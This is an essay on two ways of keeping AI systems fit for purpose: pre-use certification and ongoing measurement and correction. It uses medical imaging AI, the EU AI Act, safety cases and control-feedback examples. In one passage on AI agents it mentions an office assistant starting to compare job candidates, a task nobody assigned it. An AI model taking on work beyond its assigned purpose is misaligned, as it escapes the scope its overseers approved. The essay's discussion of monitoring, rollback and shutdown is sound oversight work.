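# Certification and continuous convergence: two ways to keep AI systems fit for purpose

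## What it means to keep an AI system fit for purpose

Hospitals, banks and carmakers use AI systems for tasks in which a mistake can lose someone money or harm their health, so somebody has to decide whether a system is good enough for its task. There are two broad ways to decide. Under certification, an assessor checks a particular version of the system against a standard, normally before anyone uses it, and approves it for a particular use. Under continuous convergence, the people responsible for the system keep measuring it while it is in use, and correct it whenever its performance leaves an acceptable range. Most arrangements combine the two.

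### How a system that passed its tests can stop being fit

Software that sorts brain scans by urgency is a simple example. In a busy hospital, CT scans wait in a queue until a radiologist reads them. The software analyses each new scan and flags those that seem to show bleeding or a blocked artery, so the radiologist can read them first. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, such tools are in routine use in several European health systems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, wrote to health care providers about the blocked-artery versions in *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022). The FDA stressed that the software only sets priorities. A scan without a flag may still show a blocked artery, the product may not cover every artery in the brain, and a physician still has to read every scan.

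An AI product may change after it has passed its tests. Its maker may release a new version, or, if the product runs on another company's model, that company may update the model without telling anyone. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives such unannounced updates as a reason why a system can pass today and fail tomorrow. Even a good update can make some results worse, and a hospital with test results for only the old version would not know. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of one commercial product on 117,709 Norwegian breast screening examinations. The newer version gave its top risk score to 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 642 with the older version. But 11 cancers that had the top score under the old version lost it under the new one, including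 three that both radiologists had thought suspicious. The newer version also gave the top score to 963 of the 3,071 false alarms (examinations after which doctors had recalled a woman and found no cancer), up from 774.

The product can also stay the same while things around it change. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, applied the same version of Google's mammography software to images from five British screening services. The software recommended recalling 6.3 per cent of women imaged on an older X-ray machine and 10.9 per cent of those imaged on a newer machine by the same manufacturer. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the two groups of women rather than between the machines.

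The way people use a system can change too. The FDA sent its letter because reports from real use suggested that some providers did not know what the triage software was for. A doctor who treats an unflagged scan as a clear one can miss a stroke, even though the software works just as it did in testing. Users may also stop responding to alerts. *From model failure to system harm* cites research in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the alerts repeated.

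Finally, a part can fail, such as the connection that carries images from the scanner to the scan software. If the connection drops, no flags appear, and to a radiologist who does not know about the fault, this looks the same as a run of normal scans. Faults of this general kind are not rare among approved devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices, 40 of which had been recalled by their manufacturers, for a total of 113 recalls. Software problems accounted for 85 of the recalls, and they included scans that went missing or went to several patients' files. A later study of 903 devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked at the problems that users had reported. No one kind of problem stood out, though the numbers are small: problems with how people used the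 software came up for 12 of the recalled devices, problems with its operation for 11, and unexpected output for 10.

### Definitions

A system is fit for purpose when it performs a stated task, for stated users in a stated setting, with errors and harms within agreed limits. Fitness therefore depends on both the software and its circumstances. The triage product is fit for prioritizing scans but not for ruling out a stroke. It may also be fit in a hospital with one kind of scanner but not in a hospital with another.

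The acceptable range is the set of agreed limits on performance and harm outside which somebody must correct, restrict or withdraw the system. For the triage software, these limits might cover the share of bleeds it misses, the number of false flags in a day and the minutes between scan and flag. *High Time for Pathology AI*, which deals with software that reads tissue samples, recommends a warning threshold and a stop threshold. Crossing either should trigger an investigation, a supervised update or, if safety is at stake, a temporary suspension. Each update should also come with a plan for rollback, which means returning to an earlier version that worked.

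Drift is a change over time in a system's behaviour or performance. The cause can be in the system, such as an unannounced model update, or in its surroundings, such as a new X-ray machine. A system that drifts but stays within its acceptable range is still fit for purpose.

### The two models side by side

Certification is the approval of a defined version of a system for a defined use, after somebody has checked evidence against a standard. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes an unusually clear form of it. A public authority first sets an acceptable probability of failure (δ) and the range of disturbances (ε) over which that limit must hold. The developer then runs statistical tests to check whether the system's probability of failure stays below δ. If the system passes, it gets a certificate with a defined scope. The certificate lapses when a defined trigger occurs, and the developer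 must then recertify the system. The worked example is an automatic emergency brake for cars.

Continuous convergence means repeatedly measuring a system in use, comparing it with an acceptable range and correcting it until it is back within that range. The British mammography study includes a small example, in which Kelly and colleagues ran the software at 12 London screening sites without letting its results affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold for recommending a recall using images from around 2016, and in 2023 that threshold was much too sensitive. The software recommended recalling 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the human first readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent. The second rate was still about twice that of the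 human readers, so one correction was probably not enough there. The software's ability to rank suspicious images above normal ones had held up throughout, but the threshold for turning its scores into recommendations had gone out of date.

| | Certification | Continuous convergence |
|---|---|---|
| What is under judgement | A defined version, for a defined use | Whatever is running now, in its actual setting |
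| When | Normally before use, and again after expiry or a major change | Repeatedly, for as long as the system is in use |
| Who judges | The provider, an independent body or a regulator | Usually the developer or the organisation using the system, sometimes with outside auditors |
| Evidence | Test results, studies and design documents | Current error rates, human checks on samples, incident reports |
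| After a bad result | The system does not get approval, and its maker must fix it or give up | Somebody adjusts, restricts, rolls back or withdraws a system already in use |

Both models need somebody to decide beforehand how much error is tolerable, but they differ in what a good result entitles people to believe. A certificate supports the belief that the system will be fit for purpose as long as the system and its setting stay close enough to what the assessor examined. A good measurement under continuous convergence supports the belief that the system is fit now, provided the measurement can detect the errors that matter. For the triage software, this means a person must also read the unflagged scans, because otherwise nobody can count the bleeds it misses. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* raises the same problem for software that replaces the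 radiologist altogether, because the usual audits, which look for discrepancies in radiologists' reports, are no longer available. The paper suggests having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the software called normal.

### Where the models come from

Certification in this sense descends from type approval, in which an authority examines one design and its approval covers every unit the manufacturer builds to that design. In aviation, the standard example, the United States began to license aircraft designs under the Air Commerce Act of 1926. The method suits products whose design stays fixed after the examination, and for a long time the software on board stayed fixed too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind safety arguments in aerospace, rail and nuclear power: engineers know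 the specification, the same inputs give the same outputs, and once the system has passed against fixed requirements, the argument for its safety largely holds until the next design change or certification cycle. Lee and colleagues think AI undermines this reasoning, partly because the owner of an AI product often cannot freeze it when another company maintains the model inside.

*HUCAN*, by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, reaches a similar view in aviation. It reports on a European research project about certifying highly automated air traffic management systems, and concludes that certification has to change from a single event into a process that runs through the system's whole life. This is a recommendation, and the project's main product is a method for designing systems with certification in mind from the start, so the project does not show how well lifelong certification would work.

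Continuous convergence comes from control engineering, where a controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to shrink the difference. A thermostat does this with temperature and an autopilot with an aircraft's course. The word "convergence" comes from one application of this idea to computers. In 1993 Mark Burgess, a physicist by training working at a university in Oslo, wrote a program called CFEngine to look after large numbers of machines. He told the Modern CTO Podcast, in *How To Understand & Optimize Agentic AI Workforces with Promise Theory*, that each professor insisted on their own set-up, that the machines' configurations drifted as people used them, and that nobody could log in to thousands of computers to fix them by hand. So he installed a small software agent on every machine. An administrator writes down the state the machine should be in, and the agent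 repeatedly checks the machine and repairs any departure from that state.

Burgess (2005), in *A Tiny Overview of Cfengine*, gives the condition that a repair has to satisfy. Write *q* for any state the machine might be in, *q*₀ for the state that the policy declares, and *Ô* for the repair. Then

*Ô q* = *q*₀ and *Ô q*₀ = *q*₀.

The first equation means that the repair brings the machine to the declared state from any starting state. The second means that the repair changes nothing once the machine is there. Burgess points out that convergence is stronger than idempotence, *Ô*² = *Ô*, which only requires that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. An operation that always left a machine in the same wrong state would be idempotent, but it would not converge. He had named the idea in a 1998 essay on "computer immunology", and by 2005 CFEngine was running on close to a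 million machines. His later article *Testable System Administration* compares the process to an autopilot and adds that if you can always repair a machine's state, its starting state no longer matters much.

Continuous convergence for AI has the same aim as Burgess's method but lacks the guarantee in his equations. His 2005 paper separates properties that an administrator can decide, such as who may open a file, from those that the environment controls, such as how many people are logged in. An agent can repair the first kind outright, but it can only learn about and regulate the second kind over time. The share of bleeds that a triage product misses seems much closer to the second kind, because no command sets it back to 2 per cent. An AI developer can retrain the model, move a threshold or return to an old version, but then has to measure again to see whether the change helped.

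Burgess has since written about AI agents in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026). He rejects the part of control theory that assumes a central controller issuing commands, because independent agents may not receive or follow them. He also notes that a chatbot's response to an instruction is not precisely predictable. Yet he holds that outcomes with a convergent fixed point (a state, like *q*₀, that a system returns to and then stays in) are the only plausible safeguard where safety is critical. He argues for this from general principles and reports no tests on AI models.

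### An unofficial name and its relatives

"Continuous convergence" is not an established regulatory term. Burgess uses the terms "convergence" and "convergent maintenance", and CFEngine's makers still use "convergence" for what their agent does, but published work on AI governance does not seem to use the full phrase in the sense given here.

The nearest established term is continuous assurance. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses it for justified confidence in a system that covers its design, operation and later modification. The paper lists several neighbouring terms, including "runtime certification" and "through-life assurance". The term also appears in general policy writing, such as *Agile AI governance* (Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga, 2026), an article for the World Economic Forum. Continuous assurance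 need not include correction, because an assurer can establish that a system has left its acceptable range and leave the repair to somebody else. It also need not mean constant testing. *R-BED* (2026) sets out a continuous assurance scheme that combines continuous monitoring with reviews on fixed dates, scheduled attempts to break the system and fresh assessments after particular events.

Dynamic certification keeps the certificate but lets its status or scope change as evidence comes in. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), writing about EU cybersecurity law, describes conformity as "a live subscription rather than a snapshot". Lifecycle regulation is a broader term for any regime in which a regulator's requirements continue after a product goes on sale.

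### Why neither model exists in pure form

Certification and continuous convergence are ideal types, simplified models that make real arrangements easier to compare. Approved products still receive scrutiny once they are on the market. All the recalls described above involved devices that the FDA had already let onto the market, and the FDA acknowledged in its 2022 letter that performance in clinical practice may not match the data from before approval. Continuous convergence usually begins with some sort of test. Kelly and colleagues evaluated the mammography software on 115,973 women's past images before installing it anywhere, and even CFEngine cannot start until an administrator has decided what counts as a healthy machine.

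Some schemes deliberately combine the two approaches. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes a specification called CABCA, under which certification can draw on a steady supply of new evidence. European law leans further towards certification. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that both ways a provider can show that a high-risk AI system meets the EU's AI Act presuppose an assessment at one point in time, even though some systems keep learning afterwards.

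Hospital practice can be closer to pure certification than a regulator would like. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, write that AI tools for radiology commonly run without any monitoring once a hospital has installed them. They built a second system to check such a tool's answers case by case, and tested it on the task of finding bleeds in brain scans.

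## The case for approving a system before it is used

If a hospital never tests an AI tool after installing it, patients depend on the checks made beforehand. Supporters of certification want those checks to be thorough, and they want the checker to be able to keep a system out of use until its maker has shown that it is fit for a stated purpose.

### The steps of a certification

A certification begins with the intended purpose. The maker of the brain-scan software might write that radiologists in emergency departments will use it to decide which adult head scans to read first. The assessor needs this statement because the same software can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, compare AI safety practice with the engineering of critical systems such as flight controls. They note that the US Federal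 Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and that it looks at software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane.

The maker then sets the requirements by working out how the system could hurt somebody in that setting and setting a limit for each danger. For the scan software, the dangers include a missed bleed, so many false flags that radiologists start to ignore them, and a broken connection that nobody notices. Bloomfield and Rushby think safety engineering is most likely to go wrong at this stage. They write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the finished system against its safety requirements, and they trace the failures to the requirements themselves. An assessor who accepts the wrong requirements can approve a dangerous system even if it passes every test. The FAA certified the Boeing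 737 MAX, for example, although the engineers had not dealt properly with the danger that its flight-control software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor.

The maker then freezes a version and tests it. The results count only for that version, so the maker has to record exactly what it tested. For the scan software, the test would use scans not used in training, preferably from hospitals like those that will buy the product. Somebody other than the developers then reviews the results and the design documents. In safety-critical industries, the more dangerous the system, the more independent the reviewer has to be.

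If the assessor is satisfied, the maker gets a certificate that names the version, the purpose, the conditions of use and an expiry date. The assessor can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements.

### Safety cases

Test results require interpretation, so the assessor also needs an argument that connects them to safety. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose such arguments, now prefer the broader term "assurance case".

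The main claim of a hypothetical safety case for the scan software might be that no patient with a bleed waits longer for a radiologist because of the software. Three smaller claims could support it: the software flags at least 95 per cent of bleeds, radiologists read every unflagged scan within an hour, and an alarm sounds if scans stop reaching the software. The evidence would be a test on scans with known diagnoses, the hospital's record of reading times, and a trial in which an engineer unplugs the connection.

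This argument has a gap. The software will miss some bleeds, and those patients will wait behind everybody it flagged by mistake. They may wait longer than they would have without the software, even if a radiologist reads their scans within the hour. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing assurance cases, a reviewer would record this doubt as a "defeater". The maker must then refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The method also asks for deductive steps, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims are.

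Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a test measured from what people want to conclude from it. A test may show that the software flagged 95 of 100 bleeds. The hospital wants to know whether the software will flag about 95 per cent of bleeds in its own patients, and that follows only if the hospital's patients and scanners resemble those in the test. The mammography software's different recall rates on two X-ray machines suggest that an assessor should not assume they do.

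### Why testing alone is not enough

A longer test does not always solve the problem. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that people also need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety depends on.

Testing alone would take too long to show that some critical systems are reliable enough. Suppose that each use of a system fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough failure-free uses to bring this chance down to 0.05, or about 3/*p*. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 3,000 tests without a failure. But Bloomfield and Rushby give 10⁻⁹ failures per hour as an example of a target for a critical system. To show that a system meets this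 target, a tester would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Aircraft makers can support claims like this because engineers know how conventional software works and can reason about what it will do. Nobody understands a large machine-learning model that well, so assessors have to test it from the outside, for example with random inputs or deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods give very low confidence. They would treat the AI as an untrusted component and add a guard, a separate and preferably simpler program that checks the AI's output before it can do harm. The assessor then judges the whole system, including the guard and the people who use it.

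Both papers draw on experience in other industries, and neither reports trials on AI products. Their objection to testing also matters less when people can tolerate a fairly high error rate. If a hospital accepts that triage software will miss one bleed in twenty, it can learn a lot from testing the software on a few thousand suitable scans.

A guard can sometimes provide a mathematical guarantee. Suppose an AI model recommends a dose of anaesthetic *f*(*x*) for patient *x*, and *L*(*x*) is the highest safe dose for that patient. The guard passes on whichever is smaller:

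*g*(*x*) = min(*f*(*x*), *L*(*x*)), so *g*(*x*) ≤ *L*(*x*) for every *x*.

The guard keeps the patient's dose within the limit, however badly the model performs. Monitoring could not establish this guarantee, because it covers only patients the hospital has already treated. The guarantee holds only if the guard works as designed, the limit is right, and somebody enters the patient's weight correctly. It does not prevent a dose that is too low.

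Bloomfield and Rushby have a similar worry about "guaranteed safe AI", a proposal to prove that an AI system is safe using a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a program that checks one against the other. They say the proposal covers only three of the eight steps in traditional safety engineering. It leaves out the search for hazards, which they consider one of the hardest steps.

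### How the EU AI Act assesses a system

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts much of this into law. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, and AI in these products can count as high-risk if it affects safety.

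The provider of a high-risk system (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements, before selling it. In some cases the provider does this itself, and in others it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the job. The table lists the assessment routes from the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the time limits in *Article 44* and the current starting dates.

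| Type of system | Who assesses it | Maximum life of a certificate | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied European standards; otherwise a notified body | Four years, if a notified body issues one | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III uses, such as recruitment | The provider | No certificate from a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
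| AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | The provider or a notified body, depending on the product's own law | Five years, if a notified body issues one | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in Annex I products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before the new dates are largely exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A company that has sold even one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without an assessment. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

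Self-assessment under Annex VI of the Act consists of three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements, and confirms that the design process and the monitoring plan match the documentation. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can therefore approve its own product. The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess such systems.

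Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. After approving the quality management system, it keeps it under surveillance and audits it periodically. The body can also run its own tests. Certificates expire, and the provider can renew one only after a new assessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. Self-assessed systems have no such certificate, so these time limits don't apply to them.

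### Changes and monitoring after approval

If a provider substantially modifies an approved system, the Act treats the result as a new system, which needs a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example.

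If a system keeps learning while in use, its provider can avoid a new assessment by defining the changes in advance and including them in the first assessment. Those changes then do not count as a substantial modification. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly, and an assessor who accepts a very broad description approves versions that do not exist yet.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), which Daniel Schnurr wrote for a Brussels think tank in June, finds the boundary unclear even in ordinary cases. One of his examples is a retailer's tool for ranking outside job applicants. If the retailer also starts to use it for internal promotions, with new data and a feature that analyses video, this is probably a substantial modification. But Schnurr is less sure about several other changes:

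- The retailer retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- The personnel department changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using settings that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose AI model inside the tool with a newer one.

His second example is a hospital that connects AI systems from different vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor then recalibrates its product, as its approved plan allows, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. But the unchanged ward system now receives scores unlike those on which its vendor validated it, so its alarms may become less reliable. Patients may therefore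 be at greater risk without any vendor having made a substantial modification.

AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, can also take on tasks nobody chose them for. An employer might provide an agent as a general office assistant, and the agent might start comparing job candidates. The Act's test is whether a system has changed from its assessed purpose, but a general-purpose assistant never had an assessed purpose. Schnurr also worries that many small updates could add up to a large change. He suggests periodically reviewing their combined effect, though he notes that this would add to companies' costs.

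The study appeared in a series that received money or advice from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Companies that update software often would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification, and Schnurr recommends excluding routine updates from it. His examples are still useful because an assessor would have to decide similar cases. When he wrote, the Commission was preparing guidelines on the subject.

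The July amendments also partly answered his question about what companies owe each other. If one company turns another's product into a high-risk system, the original provider must now supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the product can fail, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

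After approval, *Article 72* also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and use it to evaluate whether the system still complies. Where relevant, they must study how it interacts with other AI systems, which could help with the hospital example. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the first assessment covers it. But Article 72 does not set how often a provider must measure performance or how large a decline requires action. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template.

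### Why approve first?

Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, set out an early version of the case in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He proposed a federal agency that would classify algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm. The agency could keep some off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective, and could also impose disclosure rules and limits on use. Tutt thought that criminal law and lawsuits would not work well on their own, partly because it can be hard to tell who is responsible for an algorithm's behaviour. His comparison with medicines has a weakness, because software often changes after approval, while a drug's formula normally stays the same.

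A regulator has the most leverage before release, when the maker loses money while it waits for permission and so has a strong reason to supply evidence and fix faults. After release, the regulator has to build a case. Under the amended AI Act, for example, the Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems based on general-purpose models. It needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it can open a formal investigation. It must also send the company its preliminary findings before it decides, and give it access to the file. Meanwhile, customers may have come to depend on the product. The office can still order a recall or impose daily penalties, but people may already have suffered harm, some of it irreversible. This argument has little force for self-assessed systems, because their makers do not need permission.

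The people most exposed to a system usually cannot test it. A rejected job applicant cannot compare the decision with the software's decisions about thousands of others. A patient with a suspected stroke is in no position to ask for error rates. Even a hospital may not have enough scans with known diagnoses to test a product before buying it. One competent assessor can test the system for all of them, and can ask the maker for information it would not give a customer.

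A common standard can also protect careful companies from competitors that save money by testing less. If every maker of triage software has to meet the same limit on missed bleeds, none can gain by ignoring it. The EU's rules fall short of this because a company that sold its product before the starting date can keep selling the same model without an assessment, while a newcomer with an identical product has to complete one.

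Finally, a certificate makes somebody answerable for a definite claim. If a maker says that the hospital used the product for the wrong purpose or expected too much of it, both sides can check the purpose and limits stated in the certificate. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This accountability works best when one company controls the product. In Schnurr's hospital, each vendor answers for its own system, but it is unclear who answers for the combination.

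### Formality and small firms

Critics say certification turns into a formality, as makers learn which documents assessors like to see and assessors get used to accepting them. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this danger and name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance work. The AI Act is most vulnerable to it where providers assess their own systems. A provider can even decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, although the provider must document its reasons and an authority can overrule it.

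To keep the check from becoming a formality, assessors can run their own tests and ask somebody to write a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe. They also need to be willing to refuse approval. We don't know whether Europe's notified bodies will do this under the AI Act, because the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. Even a routine assessment has some value, because it makes the provider write down the system's purpose, limits and test results before anything goes wrong. Investigators can later compare the system with that record. I would not expect this to reassure a job applicant whose application went through a self-assessed system, but it gives them more than no assessment would.

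The other common objection is that certification shuts out small firms. They must pay for it before the product has earned anything, and they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost. The AI Act lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and the July amendments extended this option to slightly larger firms. The amendments also let many small and medium-sized companies follow simpler rules for quality management, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest. Their systems must still provide the same level of protection. These measures reduce the paperwork but not the number of scans that a convincing test requires.

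A small firm that builds on a large company's model also needs information that only the large company has, but that company may not have to help if it has ruled out high-risk uses. A separate rule, with no such opt-out, requires component suppliers to agree in writing what help they will give. Schnurr finds it unclear which rule prevails.

Certification can also help a small firm. A hospital that has never heard of the firm may trust a notified body's assessment, whereas a large competitor can rely on its reputation. But stricter outside checks would make certification more expensive as well as less of a formality. The obvious compromise is to require outside assessment only where mistakes are most serious, and the EU does this only roughly. For example, a recruitment tool can go on sale there without outside assessment, even though it could wrongly reject thousands of applicants.

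## The case for continuous measurement and correction

A recruitment tool sold in Europe without an outside assessment will still make thousands of decisions that somebody could check. Supporters of continuous convergence regard such decisions as the best evidence of whether a system is fit for purpose. They want somebody to keep checking these decisions while the system is in use, and to have the power to correct the system when it falls short.

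### The correction loop

The first step is to set an acceptable range. A hospital might decide that its triage software should miss no more than 5 per cent of bleeds and flag between 8 and 12 per cent of all scans. Each limit needs a reason. The upper limit on flags keeps radiologists from ignoring them, and the lower limit helps the hospital notice a sudden drop, which may mean that the software has started to miss bleeds.

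Somebody then measures the system. The software's logs give the flag rate, but radiologists have to read the unflagged scans to find the miss rate. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which offers a rating scale for outside reviewers, describes good monitoring as covering incoming data, outputs, how people use the system and its wider effects. It also calls for regular interviews with users and the people affected. An interview might reveal that radiologists have stopped looking at the flags, which the software's output logs would not show.

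When a measurement falls outside the range, the team has to find out why. A jump in flags could come from a new scanner, a software update or a change in the patients, and each needs a different remedy. Diagnosis is harder when a system has several parts. *AI Assurance* gives the example of a chatbot that looks up company documents before it answers. If an answer is wrong, the chatbot may have found the wrong documents or misread the right ones, and the team can't tell which from the answer alone.

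The correction can be as small as a new threshold. The team can also restrict the system to cases it handles well, roll it back, retrain it or withdraw it. *AI Application Operations* (2026) recommends trying a new version on a small share of the work, or running it in the background, and using the measurements to decide whether to replace the old one. It also recommends runbooks, written instructions that set out who deals with a fault, how to assess it and what to fall back on.

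Rollback needs preparation too. If a hospital changes its database so that only the newest version of the software can read it, the hospital can no longer go back to the old version. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) would bar such a system from safety-relevant work until its operators can again roll it back or shut it down. Withdrawal is the only correction that works from any starting point, as Burgess's repair does, but it also ends whatever good the system was doing.

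The team then measures again, because a sensible correction may not work. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) describes an attempt to stabilize a model's results using focal loss, a training method that gives more weight to examples the model handles poorly. It made no meaningful difference. The paper suggests that a fix designed to improve accuracy may leave other problems in place.

Finally, the team reconsiders the range itself. It might learn that radiologists can handle flags on 15 per cent of scans without slowing down, or that a 5 per cent miss rate is too high for one kind of bleed.

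### Corrections that are too strong or too late

A team can go through all these steps and still fail to keep a system in range. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson (2004) lists four conditions for controlling any system, drawn from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. The controller needs a goal, a way to change the system, a way to find out what state the system is in, and a model of how it behaves. A hospital that rents its triage software may have the goal and the measurements but no way to change the software except to switch it off.

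The corrections must also be about the right size and come at about the right time. They must bring the system back into range after any likely disturbance, and do so faster than new disturbances push it out.

Suppose the hospital wants the software to flag 10 per cent of scans, and a new scanner raises the rate to 18 per cent. Every Monday the team moves the threshold. Write *x*ₜ for the gap between the actual rate and the target in week *t*, and *k* for the fraction of the measured gap that the team tries to remove. Then

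*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ − *k x*ₜ.

If *k* is 0.5, the gap halves every week. If *k* is 1, it disappears at once. Above 1 the correction overshoots. At 2 the rate swings back and forth forever, and above 2 the swings grow. A careful team could still end up with *k* = 2 if it believes the threshold has half its real effect, because it will then move the threshold twice as far as it should.

Now suppose the figures take an extra week to compile, so that the team corrects for the gap of the week before:

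*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ − *k x*ₜ₋₁.

The table shows the percentage of scans flagged under four policies.

| Week | Half the gap, fresh figures | Twice the gap, fresh figures | Whole gap, late figures | Half the gap, late figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 14 | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 10.3 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 6 | 10.1 | 18 | 18 | 9 |

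Removing the whole gap would have worked immediately if the figures had been fresh. Because the figures arrive late, the team reaches the target in week 2, then reads the figures for week 1 and corrects the same problem again. The flag rate falls to 2 per cent, and the software probably misses many bleeds. If the team removes half the gap instead, the rate is back in range by week 3 despite the delay.

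If new disturbances add *d* points to the flag rate every week, and the figures are up to date, the gap settles at *d*/*k* instead of shrinking to zero. With a drift of one point a week, a team that removes half the gap each week can hold the rate at 12 per cent, the edge of the range. With a drift of two points a week, the rate would stay at 14 per cent for as long as the drift lasted.

Leveson notes that organisations often deal with delays by giving control to people closer to the process, who get information sooner. That is a reason for hospitals rather than regulators to make the weekly adjustments. With AI agents, even the hospital may be too slow. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* requires overseers to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the system can carry it out, and a weekly report comes too late to stop a payment that an agent makes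 in a second.

### What safety research adds

Safety researchers studied ferries, refineries and power stations for decades before anyone had to supervise an AI agent, and they came to doubt that an organisation could set up its safeguards once and leave them. Jens Rasmussen, who worked on industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl happened because organisations had drifted towards the boundary of safe operation under pressure to cut costs, rather than because unrelated failures coincided.

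He attributed the drift to the freedom people have in how they do their jobs. Managers push them towards cheaper methods, and they look for ones that take less effort. Both pressures lead away from bankruptcy and overwork, and so towards the remaining boundary, where the work stops being safe. Backup safeguards can hide how close that boundary is, because one can lapse with no visible effect. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, people responsible for its design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each made decisions that saved time or money, and none of them could see the combined effect.

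A hospital could drift in the same way. It might start by having a radiologist check 200 unflagged scans a week, find few errors, and cut the sample to 50 when the department gets busy. The smaller sample would not harm any patient right away, but the hospital would take longer to notice the next fault.

Rasmussen did not expect wider safety margins to solve this, because people tend to use up the extra margin. He preferred to identify the boundary, make it visible to the people doing the work and let them practise near it. He also wanted organisations to manage risk through feedback, and warned that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". His evidence came mostly from accidents, so it cannot show how often organisations drift and then recover without an accident.

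Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built on his work. She defines safety management as a continuous task of keeping a system's behaviour within limits, and thinks preventing individual parts from failing is not enough. One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England. Its designers had told the programmers that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. The computer had just added a catalyst and was starting to increase the cooling water when it received a warning about low oil in a gearbox. Although every part worked as specified, the computer held the water at a low rate, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air.

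She also describes accidents in which operators tried to open a valve and an indicator showed it as open when it was still shut. The indicator detected only whether the valve had power. A hospital dashboard that shows that the triage software is running has the same weakness, since the software can run all day without finding a single bleed.

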